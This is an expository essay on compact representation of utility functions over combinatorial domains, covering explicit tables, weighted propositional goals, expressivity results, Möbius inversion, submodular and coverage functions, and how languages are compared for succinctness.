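# How compactly a utility function can be written, and why it depends on the language

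## Utility functions over many variables, and why they are not written as tables

A utility function assigns a real number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and bidders, and AI researchers use them to state what a planning program should aim for. Much of the theory simply assumes a utility function u, but anyone who wants to use a particular u has to write it down, and the length of that description depends heavily on the notation. The study of short notations is called compact preference representation, and it draws on logic, economics and computer science.

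A utility function carries more information than a ranking. Suppose someone prefers chocolate to strawberries and strawberries to potatoes. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives these foods utilities of 20, 8 and 2, so the difference between chocolate and potatoes is three times the difference between strawberries and potatoes. A ranking leaves out these differences, which matter under uncertainty. *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992) explains that an agent choosing between gambles compares probability-weighted averages of utility, which can't be calculated from a ranking alone.

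### From ten pieces of fruit to 10^90 bundles

Uckelman (2009), in *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, uses a basket of fruit to introduce the difficulty. If a guest may take one of ten different pieces, there are ten outcomes, and most people could easily put a number on each. If the guest may take any combination, each piece is either in the bundle or not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 bundles, including the empty one. With 20 pieces there are over a million bundles. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

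A combinatorial domain is a set of outcomes that are each formed by choosing a value for each of several variables. Endriss (2009), in *Computational Social Choice*, lists everyday examples, including a referendum on several propositions at once and the allocation of indivisible goods. Ten such goods can go to five people in 5^10 = 9,765,625 ways, though a person who cares only about her own share has just 2^10 = 1,024 bundles to consider. For an agent that acts over time, an outcome may be a whole history, which makes the number of outcomes even larger.

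Most of the theory assumes that every variable has two values, true and false. An outcome is then the set X of variables that are true, |X| is the number of variables in that set, and n variables give 2^n outcomes. The assumption is not very restrictive, because a variable with more values can be coded as several two-valued variables, as Uckelman does. For example, two of them have four combinations, enough for a variable with three values. The fourth combination stands for nothing, and a large negative utility keeps it from ever coming out best.

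A quantity grows polynomially if it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, and exponentially if it grows like a constant greater than 1 raised to the power n.

| n | n^2 | n^3 | 2^n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 300 | 90,000 | 27,000,000 | about 2 × 10^90 |

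At n = 10, n^3 and 2^n are almost equal, so small examples can mislead. Doubling n multiplies n^3 by eight but squares 2^n. An exponential with a smaller base also overtakes n^3, only later. For example, 1.1^n is still below 14,000 at n = 100, but at n = 1,000 it is about 2.5 × 10^41, while n^3 is one billion.

### The explicit form

The most direct way to write a utility function is as a table of outcomes and their utilities. This is the explicit form, and by convention it omits outcomes with zero utility. Unlike some shorter notations, it can represent any utility function over finitely many outcomes.

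The function u(X) = |X| can be stated completely, for any number of items, as "every item is worth one point". Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues use it in *Multiagent Resource Allocation in k-additive Domains* to show how large the table can get. Every nonempty bundle has a utility of at least 1, so the rule about zeros removes only the empty bundle, and 2^n − 1 entries remain for n items. For three items, the table has seven entries, with a value of 1 for each single item, 2 for each pair and 3 for all three together. For twenty items, it has 1,048,575 entries.

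A plain sum like this function can be written as a list with one value for each item. In one of Uckelman's examples the banana is worth 3, the fig 2 and the grapefruit 1, so the three together are worth 6. With ten items, ten such numbers determine the value of all 1,024 bundles. But items often interact. A second ice cream cone is worth less than the first to most people, and neighbouring plots of land may be worth more together than apart. A list of ten numbers can't represent either interaction. A table can represent any interaction but may need up to 1,024 entries, and the interesting notations lie somewhere between the two.

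### What a table costs

When there are few items, storage is the least of the problems with a full table. At eight bytes a number, a table for 20 items takes only about 8 megabytes. A table for 40 items takes nearly 9 terabytes, and one for 300 would be too large to store anywhere.

If a person has to supply the numbers, tables become impractical with far fewer variables. *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a vote on ten yes/no issues, where voters are unlikely to spend a few hours going through 2^10 alternatives. At ten seconds each, those 1,024 alternatives would take almost three hours, and the alternatives for twenty issues would take 121 days without sleep. AI researchers had long made the same complaint about probabilities, under the slogan "too many numbers!", and Bacchus and Grove (1995) pointed out in *Graphical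 models for preference and utility* that it also applies to utilities.

In combinatorial auctions, which governments use to sell radio spectrum, bidders name prices for whole bundles of items. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) assumes that bidders cannot report their full value function except in the smallest auctions. In its simulations, each bidder answers 100 questions, fewer than a tenth of the entries in a table for ten items, and a neural network estimates the rest. The auction lost 4.8% of the achievable value in the most realistic setting and essentially nothing in two others. This result presumably depends on the simulated bidders having regular preferences that the network can learn. For arbitrary preferences, Soumalias and colleagues cite a proof by Nisan and Segal that full efficiency requires an exponential number of bids.

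Even when computers already hold all the numbers in a utility table, sending the table can take too much communication. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives the usual target for auctions, which is for the bidders to find a good division of the items while exchanging an amount of data polynomial in the number of bidders and items. A bidder's table is exponential in the number of items, so sending it would miss the target. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, call a bidder succinct if polynomial communication is enough to convey the bidder's entire valuation, as it is for someone who wants only one particular set of items. If every bidder is succinct, they can all send their entire valuations and still meet the target.

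Somewhat surprisingly, adding succinct bidders can lower the total value that an auction can guarantee. Qiu and colleagues add them to an auction with many subadditive bidders, who never value two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values. These bidders' valuations are generally too long to send. With subadditive bidders alone, polynomial communication can guarantee half of the best achievable total value. With the succinct bidders added, the guarantee drops to about a third.

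Large tables also take a long time to search. To find the best outcome, a computer reads through the entries once and remembers the highest number. This is efficient relative to the length of the table, since the time is proportional to it, but the table can be extremely long. At a billion entries a second, searching a full table takes 13 days for 50 variables and about 4 × 10^13 years for 100. Endriss concludes that we learn little from a proof that a problem is easy relative to the size of its input if the input is far longer than it had to be.

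Even with unlimited memory and time, a reader would have to reconstruct the guest's wishes from the pattern of numbers in a table. Suppose, adapting Uckelman's example, that the guest is allergic to cherries and gives one point to any bundle without them, including the empty one. The guest also plans a dessert with lime and mango, and gives five points to any bundle containing both. Over ten pieces of fruit, these two wishes produce a table with 640 nonzero entries: 384 bundles worth 1, 128 worth 5 and 128 worth 6. If the guest decides that the dessert is worth only four points, 256 entries change.

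Wellman and Doyle raise a similar objection on behalf of people who build planning systems. A planner for military transport may have to consider cost, delay, safety and the kind of cargo moved, but rarely all of them in the same decision. With a utility function over complete outcomes, the builder must settle every combination in advance. Wellman and Doyle would rather have separate statements about single features or small groups of features, which the planner can combine as each decision requires. Every short notation relies on some particular kind of regularity, and this one works only if preferences break up into parts of that kind. Bacchus and Grove thought they often do.

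### When a table is the right choice

A table for a utility function over three yes/no variables has at most eight entries, so there is little reason to look for another representation. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) say in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* that the choice of language is not crucial when there are few alternatives.

A table can also be the best choice for a large domain if nearly all outcomes are worth zero. Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of a function worth 1 for any bundle with exactly one item and 0 for every other bundle. With n items, its table has n entries. They compare the table with a notation that adds up bonuses and penalties for owning certain sets of items together, which needs 2^n − 1 numbers for the same function.

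Adding 1 to every utility in the example is enough to remove this advantage. The new function leads to the same choices, including choices between gambles, because every gamble's average utility rises by the same amount. But no outcome now has a utility of zero, so the table has all 2^n entries.

### Formulas with weights

A logical formula can pick out a great many outcomes at once. Let p stand for "the bundle contains the first item", q for the second, and so on. With twenty items, "p and q" is true of 262,144 bundles, and a single number attached to that formula can do the work of a number in each of those entries. The formulas in question use only "and", "or" and "not", where "or" allows both sides to be true. The literature has names for the common shapes:

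| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| atom | a variable | p |
| literal | a variable or its negation | not p |
| cube | literals joined by "and" | p and not q |
| clause | literals joined by "or" | p or not q |
| positive formula | a formula without negation | p and (q or r) |

A single literal counts as both a cube and a clause. It is also convenient to have a formula "true", which holds in every outcome.

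A weighted goal is a formula paired with a number, its weight. A goalbase is a finite collection of weighted goals, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies. Uckelman and colleagues give (p and q, 4) and (not r, 7) as examples. In a goalbase containing only these two, the bundle {p, q} satisfies both and is worth 11, {p, q, r} is worth 4, and the empty bundle is worth 7. The utility function of the guest with the allergy and the dessert can be written with two goals, (not cherry, 1) and (lime and mango, 5), instead of 640 entries. Lowering the dessert's value by a point then means changing only one number.

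A longer example, which appears in both Uckelman's dissertation and the paper by Uckelman and colleagues, has three variables and five goals:

(p or q or r, 2), (p and q, 1), (p and r, 1), (q and r, 1), (p and q and r, −2).

The goalbase represents the function u(X) = min(3, 2|X|), which gives two points per item up to a maximum of three. Swapping any two variables leaves the goalbase unchanged, so it is enough to check one bundle of each size.

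| Bundle | Goals satisfied | Sum of weights | Two per item, at most 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | none | 0 | min(3, 0) = 0 |
| {p} | p or q or r | 2 | min(3, 2) = 2 |
| {p, q} | p or q or r; p and q | 2 + 1 = 3 | min(3, 4) = 3 |
| {p, q, r} | all five | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 3 | min(3, 6) = 3 |

The first item adds two points, the second adds one, and the third adds nothing, much like the ice cream cones. The negative weight corrects for overcounting. A bundle with all three items contains three pairs and gets a point for each, but it should get only one point in total for having a second item, so the last goal subtracts two.

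A richer formula makes the correction unnecessary. The goals (p or q or r, 2) and ((p and q) or (p and r) or (q and r), 1) together denote the same function, because the second formula is true exactly when at least two items are present, and its weight is added only once, however many pairs are present.

With three items, none of this saves much space, since the table has only seven entries. With twenty items and the same ceiling of three, the table has 1,048,575 entries, while the second version still has two goals. One joins 20 atoms with "or", and the other joins 190 pairs the same way.

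A representation language consists of a set of allowed expressions and a rule for which utility function each one denotes. A language that allows only cubes excludes both of those goals, but the function can still be written briefly in it. The goal (true, 3) gives 3 points to every outcome, a cube that is true when every item is absent takes 3 away, and for each item, a cube that is true when only that item is present takes 1 away. For twenty items that makes 22 goals.

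## Expressivity: which utility functions a language can state

A list with one value for each item is short, but it can't represent the dessert wish from the fruit basket, so that wish has no list whose length we could measure. Before comparing how compactly two languages represent functions, we therefore have to know which functions each can represent.

Uckelman and colleagues write U(Φ, W) for the class of utility functions that goalbases can generate with formulas from a set Φ and weights from a set W. Allowing more formulas or more weights can enlarge this class but never shrink it. Many of the results in the table below first appeared in Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang's *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling* (2006), and Uckelman and colleagues extended them in 2009.

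In the table, a function is nonnegative if no outcome has negative utility, and monotone if adding an item to a bundle never lowers the bundle's utility. The formula "true" counts as the positive cube with no atoms.

| Formulas allowed | Any real weights | Positive weights only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| atoms | modular functions with u(∅) = 0 | the monotone ones among these |
| literals | all modular functions | all nonnegative modular functions |
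| formulas with at most k atoms | all k-additive functions | some nonnegative k-additive functions |
| cubes | all functions | all nonnegative functions |
| clauses | all functions | some nonnegative functions |
| positive formulas | all functions | all nonnegative monotone functions |
| positive cubes | all functions | some supermodular functions |
| positive clauses | all functions with u(∅) = 0 | some submodular functions |

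### From single items to groups of k

A utility function is modular if u(X ∪ Y) = u(X) + u(Y) − u(X ∩ Y) for all bundles X and Y. If Y contains only the item x, and X lacks it, the equation becomes u(X ∪ {x}) = u(X) + u({x}) − u(∅). So x adds the same amount to every bundle that doesn't contain it, and a modular function is a sum of item values plus a constant, u(∅). Weighted atoms can represent the sum but not the constant, because no atom is true in the empty bundle. Literals can represent both, because the goals (p, w) and (not p, w) together add w to every bundle, since exactly one of the two formulas is true in each bundle.

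A k-additive function allows interactions only within groups of at most k items. Formally, each set Y of at most k items has a number m(Y), and u(X) is the sum of m(Y) over all such sets Y contained in X. This is the language of positive cubes in different notation, because the cube that joins the atoms in Y is true in X exactly when X contains Y. The 1-additive functions are the modular ones, and every function of n variables is n-additive. With 20 items, a 2-additive function needs at most 211 numbers (one constant, 20 for single items and 190 for pairs), and a 3-additive function needs at most 1,351, while an arbitrary function may need all 1,048,576.

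Several fields use these functions. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) treats them as games in which every group of players can earn some amount together. Deza and Hall's *Sum of Squares Submodularity* (2025) treats set functions as polynomials. If x_p is 1 when p is true and 0 otherwise, the goal (p and q, 4) becomes the term 4·x_p·x_q, and k is the degree of the polynomial. For automated negotiation, *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) draws the issues as points and each group of interacting issues as a weighted link.

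Other formulas with at most k atoms add nothing to what positive cubes of that length can represent. Uckelman and colleagues prove this with rewriting rules. For any formulas A, B and C:

- (A and not B, w) becomes (A, w) and (A and B, −w).
- (A and (B or C), w) becomes (A and B, w), (A and C, w) and (A and B and C, −w).

The first rule gives w whenever A is true and takes it back if B is true as well. The last goal in the second rule corrects for counting w twice when B and C are both true. For example, the single goal ((p or q) and not r, 4) turns into six:

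(p, 4), (q, 4), (p and q, −4), (p and r, −4), (q and r, −4), (p and q and r, 4).

The bundle {p, q} is worth 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, as it should be, and adding r brings the total to 0. The original goal contains three atoms, and no new goal contains more. The rules never add atoms, so a goalbase whose formulas have at most k atoms represents a k-additive function. A mirror-image pair of rules turns goals into positive clauses plus "true".

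With k = n, the same argument shows that positive cubes can represent every utility function. Positive clauses can represent every function that gives the empty bundle zero, and no others, because no positive clause is true in the empty bundle.

### Möbius inversion and unique representations

A formula called Möbius inversion gives the weights of the positive cubes directly. If w(X) is the weight of the cube that joins the atoms in X, then

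w(X) = sum over Y ⊆ X of (−1)^|X\Y| · u(Y),

where |X\Y| is the number of items in X that are missing from Y. The utility of X itself counts with a plus sign, those of the sets with one item fewer count with a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating from there. Uckelman works through an example with three variables, here renamed p, q and r:

| X | u(X) | Calculation | w(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
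| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {p} | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| {q} | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| {r} | 2 | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| {p, q} | 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 | −1 |
| {p, r} | 6 | 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 | 3 |
| {q, r} | 0 | 0 − 0 − 2 + 0 | −2 |
| {p, q, r} | 7 | 7 − 0 − 6 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 − 0 | 4 |

Without the zero-weight goals, the goalbase is (p, 1), (r, 2), (p and q, −1), (p and r, 3), (q and r, −2), (p and q and r, 4). The full bundle satisfies all six goals, and the weights add up to 7.

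No other goalbase of positive cubes represents this function, apart from trivial variations such as writing "q and p" for "p and q", splitting one goal into two or adding goals with zero weight. The proof starts from the empty bundle and works upward. The only positive cube true in the empty bundle is "true", so its weight must be u(∅). The bundle {p} satisfies "true" and p, so the weight of p must be u({p}) − u(∅). In general, a bundle X satisfies exactly the cubes built from subsets of X, so the weight of the cube on X must be u(X) minus the weights of the cubes on its proper subsets. This determines every weight, so positive cubes have unique representations. Möbius inversion expresses these steps as a single formula.

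Uckelman warns that this is an inefficient way to calculate weights, since each of the 2^n weights is itself a sum of up to 2^n terms. For 20 items, the sums have 3^20 terms in total, about 3.5 billion. A quicker method starts with the table of utilities and goes through the items one by one. For each item, it takes every bundle that contains the item and subtracts the current entry for the same bundle without it. After the last item, the table contains the weights. With 20 items this takes about 10.5 million subtractions, but someone must still supply about a million utilities first.

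Positive clauses also have unique representations, with or without "true". If V is the set of all variables and u(∅) = 0, the weight of the clause that joins the atoms in X by "or" is

sum over Y ⊆ X of (−1)^(|X\Y|+1) · u(V\Y).

For a single atom p, this is u(V) − u(V\{p}), the amount lost by taking p out of the full bundle. Unique representations make it much easier to prove that a function has no short representation in a language, because there is only one representation to measure.

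General cubes don't have this property. With two variables, the goalbases

(true, 3), (p, 2)

and

(p and q, 5), (p and not q, 5), (not p and q, 3), (not p and not q, 3)

represent the same function, which is worth 5 if p is true and 3 otherwise. Counting shows why this had to happen. A cube can contain each variable, contain its negation or leave it out, so there are 3^n cubes but only 2^n outcomes. The weights are the unknowns in a system of linear equations, one equation for each outcome, and nine unknowns with four equations leave plenty of freedom. There are only 2^n positive cubes, which is just enough for one solution.

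### What happens without negative weights

Several of the goalbases so far contain negative weights. A person may find it more natural to state only what is good about an outcome, and the languages differ a lot in which utility functions they can express with positive weights alone.

General cubes with positive weights can represent every nonnegative function, and no language with only positive weights can represent any others. For each outcome with a positive utility, one can write the cube that is true only there and give it that utility as its weight. This is the explicit form written in logic.

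Clauses do much worse when all weights must be positive, as an example with two variables shows. Let u be 1 if p and q are both true and 0 otherwise. With general weights, clauses can represent this function as (p, 1), (not p, 1), (not p or not q, −1). No goalbase of positively weighted clauses can represent it. Every clause is true in at least two of the four outcomes, so any clause that is true when p and q are both true is also true in an outcome worth zero, and would give that outcome a positive utility.

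The example extends to any number of variables. A clause is true in at least half of all outcomes, because even a single literal is. So if a function is made of positively weighted clauses, its average utility over all outcomes is at least half its maximum. This rules out any function that gives positive utility to only a few outcomes. Uckelman and colleagues found no natural description of the class that remains.

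Positive formulas with positive weights represent exactly the nonnegative monotone functions. Adding items can make a positive formula true but never false, so any set of these weighted formulas gives a nonnegative monotone function. Conversely, we can represent any such function by listing its distinct values in increasing order. Each value above zero gets a formula that is true exactly when the bundle is worth at least that much, weighted by the increase from the previous value. These formulas don't need negation, because adding items to a bundle never lowers its value. In an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues, p alone is worth 2, q alone 5 and both together 6, so the goals are (p or q, 2), (q, 3) and (p and q, 1).

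The 2006 and 2009 papers both prove this direction with a different, flawed construction. It starts with goals for the best single item in a bundle, then adds goals for what pairs contribute, then triples, and so on. For example, a function may assign 1 to every bundle that contains r or both p and q, and 0 to all others. The flawed construction then produces the goals (r, 1) and (p and q, 1), so the full bundle gets 2 instead of 1. The theorem still holds because the construction by utility values always works. For this function, that construction gives the single goal (r or (p and q), 1).

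The 2009 paper left open what a language can express when it limits both the length of the formulas and the sign of the weights, including whether positively weighted cubes with at most k literals can represent every nonnegative k-additive function. An example in *Query complexity in expectation* (Kaniewski, Lee and de Wolf, 2014), a paper on how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read, shows that they can't. The function u(X) = (|X| − 1)^2 is 2-additive, with weight 1 for "true", −1 for each atom and 2 for each pair. With positive weights, some goal must be true in the empty bundle, which is worth 1, and false in every bundle with exactly one item, since those are worth 0. If the goal's formula left out some variable x, it would have the same truth value in {x} as in the empty bundle, so it has to mention all n variables. The argument applies to every kind of formula, not only to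 cubes.

### Supermodular and submodular functions

Economists usually assume that an item adds less the more a person already has, as with the ice cream cones. A function is submodular if an item never adds more as the bundle it joins grows, and supermodular if it never adds less, as with the neighbouring plots of land. Formally, u is submodular if u(X ∪ Y) + u(X ∩ Y) ≤ u(X) + u(Y) for all X and Y, and supermodular if ≥ holds instead for all X and Y. Modular functions are both. Many functions are neither, including the one in the Möbius table, where p adds 1 to the empty bundle, nothing to {q} and 4 to {r}.

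A positively weighted positive cube is a bonus for completing a set. An item can complete more sets when more of the other items are already there, so a sum of such bonuses is always supermodular, as well as nonnegative and monotone. But not every function with these three properties is such a sum. Uckelman and colleagues give the example of max(1, |X|) for three variables, which is worth 1 for no items or one item, 2 for two and 3 for all three. The first item adds nothing and the others add one each, so the function is supermodular. By Möbius inversion, "true" has weight 1, each atom 0 and each pair 1. These weights give the full bundle 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 3, so the cube with all three atoms must have weight −1.

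*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* gives the exact condition for supermodularity in terms of these weights, and it allows some of them to be negative. A function is supermodular if and only if, for any two items and any set T of other items, the weights of all cubes that contain both items and otherwise only items from T have a nonnegative sum. For max(1, |X|), the sum is 1 when T is empty and 1 − 1 = 0 when T contains the third item. A 2-additive function has no cubes larger than pairs, so the condition only requires that no pair has a negative weight. Positive cubes with positive weights can therefore express every nonnegative, monotone and supermodular function that is 2-additive, but not all of those in which triples interact.

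A positive clause with a positive weight can be read as a need that any of its items can meet. The goal (p or q, 1) is a need worth one point, which either item meets, and having both earns nothing extra. The function min(3, 2|X|), which took five goals when first introduced, takes only three in this language: (p or q, 1), (p or r, 1) and (q or r, 1). Each item meets two of the three needs, and any two items meet all of them. Functions like this, in which a bundle is worth the total weight of the needs it meets, are called coverage functions. In *Testing Coverage Functions*, Chakrabarty and Huang (2012) prove that a nonnegative function with u(∅) = 0 is a coverage function if and only if none of its clause weights is negative.

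All coverage functions are monotone and submodular. Chevaleyre and colleagues did not know whether every monotone submodular function with u(∅) = 0 is a coverage function. Uckelman and colleagues showed that some are not. Their counterexample is min(2, |X|) for three variables, which describes someone who can use any two of the items but has no use for a third. Its clause weights are 0 for each atom, 1 for each two-atom clause and −1 for the three-atom clause, so positive clauses with positive weights can't represent it.

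Checking whether any of a function's weights are negative is trivial once the weights are given, but checking whether the function is submodular can be much harder. Deza and Hall cite proofs that, for a function given by its positive-cube weights, checking submodularity takes polynomial time if the cubes have at most three atoms, but is coNP-complete for any fixed limit of four or more. No polynomial-time method therefore exists for those higher limits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

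If one can only ask for the utilities of particular bundles, the difficulty is reversed. The utilities of two suitable bundles, their union and their intersection are enough to prove that a function is not submodular. But Chakrabarty and Huang construct functions for which any proof that they are not coverage functions must include the utilities of exponentially many bundles.

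## Absolute and comparative succinctness defined

The function min(3, 2|X|) for three items has so far been written with five goals, with two and with three. Counting goals is a poor way to compare these versions, because a single goal can be arbitrarily long. Any function with only the values 0 and 1 can be written as one goal with weight 1, whose formula joins descriptions of all the outcomes worth 1 with "or".

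### Measuring the size of a goalbase

Uckelman and colleagues define the length of a formula as the number of occurrences of atoms in it, so "p and (q or not p)" has length 3. The size of a weighted goal is the length of its formula plus the number of bits in its weight. The size of a goalbase G, written size(G), is the sum of the sizes of its goals. Without the weights, the five-goal version of min(3, 2|X|) has size 12, the two-goal version 9, and the version with three positive clauses 6.

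With twenty items, the number of goals is even more misleading. The version with two goals contains 20 + 2 × 190 = 400 atoms, and the version with 22 cubes contains 20 + 20 × 20 = 420. The second version has eleven times as many goals but is only 5% larger.

Some authors also count every connective and negation, as in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015). This makes little difference, because a formula with m atoms has m − 1 connectives that join two parts and, once double negations cancel, at most 2m − 1 negations, so the longer count is never more than four times the shorter one.

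The weights can usually be ignored when measuring size. A weight of 2^n, where n is the number of variables, takes up about n bits, so weights may grow exponentially with n and still add only a polynomial amount to each goal. A weight of 2^(2^n) takes up about 2^n bits, and ignoring it would hide exponential growth. Uckelman and colleagues say that the number of bits may grow exponentially, but their argument, that the logarithm of an exponential is polynomial, shows only that the weights themselves may. Because the weights in their examples don't depend on n, they count only atoms there. An irrational weight such as √2 has no finite binary form, so counting bits makes sense only for whole numbers and fractions.

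For cubes and clauses, we can again count goals instead of atoms. No cube needs more than n literals, because repeating a literal adds nothing and a cube with both p and "not p" is never true. A goalbase of cubes therefore has at most n times as many atoms as goals, so if either number is polynomial in n, both are. Uckelman proves this for every language in which the longest formula without a shorter equivalent has polynomial length, but with general formulas, a polynomial number of goals doesn't guarantee a polynomial number of atoms.

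### The smallest goalbase for a function

A goalbase is minimal in a language if no equivalent goalbase in that language is smaller. The absolute succinctness of a function in a language is the size of its minimal goalbase there. We have to take the minimum because any representation can be padded. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with the fact that today is Monday, which can be written as "monday", "not not monday" or "monday and (rain or not rain)".

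In a language with unique representations, a function's absolute size is the size of its only representation. For three items, the only way to write min(3, 2|X|) in positive cubes is to give each atom weight 2 and each pair weight −1, which takes 9 atoms, counting repeats. In positive clauses it takes 6. These sizes again exclude the weights.

Additive functions have the same smallest size in every language of weighted formulas that allows atoms as goals. Let u(X) be the sum of the values w_x of the items x in X, with u(∅) = 0. The obvious goalbase is the list of goals (x, w_x), leaving out items worth nothing. Uckelman proves that no goalbase of any kind can be smaller:

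- Suppose a goalbase G' represents u but never mentions some item x with w_x ≠ 0.
- Adding x to the empty bundle then changes the truth value of no formula in G', so u({x}) = u(∅) = 0.
- But u({x}) = w_x, which is not zero. So G' must mention every item on the list at least once, and the list mentions each exactly once.

This proof counts only atoms, and the result can fail if we also count the bits of the weights. Suppose each of three items is worth the same amount W, which takes 100 bits. Listing each item with its weight takes 3 atoms and 300 bits, for a size of 303. We can instead use two goals, one with weight W for "an odd number of items is present" and one with weight 2W for "at least two items are present". One item is then worth W, two are worth 2W, and three are worth W + 2W = 3W. The first formula can be written with ten atoms and the second with five, and 2W takes 101 bits,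 so the total size is 15 + 100 + 101 = 216.

However, if the weights are whole numbers, the list is at most about quadratically larger than any other goalbase for the same utility function. Each w_x equals u({x}) − u(∅), so it is a sum of weights from the other goalbase, some with their signs changed. It therefore can't have more bits than all those weights together.

Richer languages make minimal goalbases much harder to recognise. A minimal goalbase never contains two equivalent formulas, since merging them would save space, but a goalbase without equivalent formulas isn't always minimal. In one of Uckelman's examples, the goals (true, 1/2), (p, 1/2) and (not p, 1/2) are pairwise inequivalent, yet together they give every outcome 1 point, just as the single goal (true, 1) does.

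Even for a single formula, the obvious version may be far from the shortest. The obvious formula for "at least two of the twenty items are present" joins 190 pairs and contains 380 atoms. We can shorten it by numbering the items from 0 to 19 in binary, with five digits each. Two different items differ in at least one digit, so at least two items are present exactly when, for some digit, an item with a 0 and an item with a 1 in that position are both present. Each digit takes 20 atoms, for a total of 100. We can reduce the total to 88 by using only four digits, letting four pairs of items share a number, and adding a separate "a and b" for each of those pairs.

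No fast general method for finding minimal goalbases exists unless P = NP. The minimal goalbase for the function that (A, 1) represents is empty exactly when the formula A is a contradiction. A fast method would therefore decide whether an arbitrary formula can be true, which is NP-complete.

### Comparing two languages

Let L and L' be two languages, and let U be a class of utility functions that both can represent. L' is at least as succinct as L on U if there are a translation f from L to L' and a polynomial p such that, for every goalbase G in L whose function belongs to U, f(G) represents the same function and

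size(f(G)) ≤ p(size(G)).

Unless someone specifies a class, U contains all the functions that both languages can represent. The four possible relations depend on the directions in which such a translation exists:

| Relation | From L to L' | From L' to L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L' is at least as succinct as L | yes | yes or no |
| L' is strictly more succinct than L | yes | no |
| L and L' are equally succinct | yes | yes |
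| L and L' are incomparable | no | no |

For example, cubes and clauses are equally succinct if all weights are allowed. The negation of a cube is a clause, so the translation replaces (p and not q, 4) with (true, 4) and (not p or q, −4). The first new goal gives every outcome 4 points, and the second takes them away wherever the cube is false. The clause for "true" is "p or not p", which has two atoms, so the translation at most triples the size of a goalbase and p(s) = 3s is enough. Translating clauses into cubes works the same way.

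The definition covers all goalbases, including needlessly long ones, but we only need to check the smallest goalbase for each utility function, since f can map every goalbase to the smallest equivalent one in L'. L' is therefore at least as succinct as L if every utility function's absolute size in L' is at most a fixed polynomial of its absolute size in L.

### Polynomial growth and families of functions

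Allowing polynomial growth makes the comparison independent of details such as whether we count connectives. It also lets us chain translations, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. If an algorithm takes polynomial time on goalbases in L', its running time on f(G) is still polynomial in the size of G.

Under this definition, some noticeable savings don't count. Uckelman and colleagues discuss a bidding language by Boutilier and Hoos that allows weights on parts of a formula as well as on the whole. Translating it into ordinary weighted goals means writing each weighted part as a separate goal. Suppose a bidder joins 100 items with "and", one after the other, and attaches a bonus to each step. The original formula has 100 atoms, while the separate goals for the steps have 2 + 3 + ... + 100 = 5,049 in total. Because this growth is only quadratic, the two languages count as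 equally succinct.

Even a translation that turns size n into size n^10 passes the test, although n^10 exceeds 2^n for every n from 2 to 58. For a domain with twenty variables, "equally succinct" may therefore mean very little in practice.

A single function cannot show that one language is more succinct than another. With twenty items, the table for min(3, 2|X|) has 1,048,575 entries and a goalbase for it has a few hundred atoms, but the polynomial p(s) = s + 100,000,000 still bounds the table's size in terms of the goalbase's. For any fixed number of variables, a large enough constant covers every such difference. The languages must therefore contain goalbases over any number of variables, and the same polynomial must work for all of them. Ruling out every polynomial requires a family of functions, usually one for each n, whose size in one language grows faster than any polynomial in their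 size in the other.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a language for reasoning about what people know. Suppose it has an operator for "Ann and Bob both know that". Without the operator, we write "Ann knows that ... and Bob knows that ...", which repeats whatever comes next. A formula with the operator n times in a row has length 2n + 3, while the expanded version has length at least 2^n. At n = 10, the lengths are 23 and at least 1,024. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call a language exponentially more succinct only if its formulas in such a family grow at most linearly while the shortest equivalents in the other language grow exponentially. The definition of "strictly more succinct" above requires only that the gap exceed every polynomial, so growth like n^(log n) is enough, although it is slower than exponential.

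### Short translations that are hard to find

The definition limits the length of f(G) but not the time needed to compute it. Cadoli and colleagues distinguish poly-size functions from poly-time functions. Computing a poly-size function may require going through all 2^n outcomes, even though the result is short.

Two languages can be equally succinct even if translating between them is computationally hard. For example, one language might allow all formulas with positive weights, and another the same formulas except contradictions. Deleting every contradiction translates a goalbase from the first language into the second, so the translation is never longer than the original. But any correct translation must return the empty goalbase exactly when all the original goals are contradictions. A polynomial-time translation would therefore decide whether a formula can be true, which is impossible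 unless P = NP.

Showing that the best outcome is harder to find in one language than in another does not prove that either language is strictly more succinct. If finding it is hard in L and easy in L', then no fast translation from L to L' exists, but as Uckelman points out, a translation that keeps the representations short might still exist.

A stronger kind of hardness repairs the argument. Suppose that some query is hard in L even if we can spend unlimited time processing the goalbase in advance, as long as the result we store has polynomial size. A short translation into a language where the query is easy would be such a result, so there can't be one. Cadoli and colleagues build a general theory on this idea, under the standard assumption that a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP does not collapse. Uckelman reports that the method works for some languages that express rankings,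 but found no query and pair of goalbase languages to which it applies.

### Formulas of bounded length

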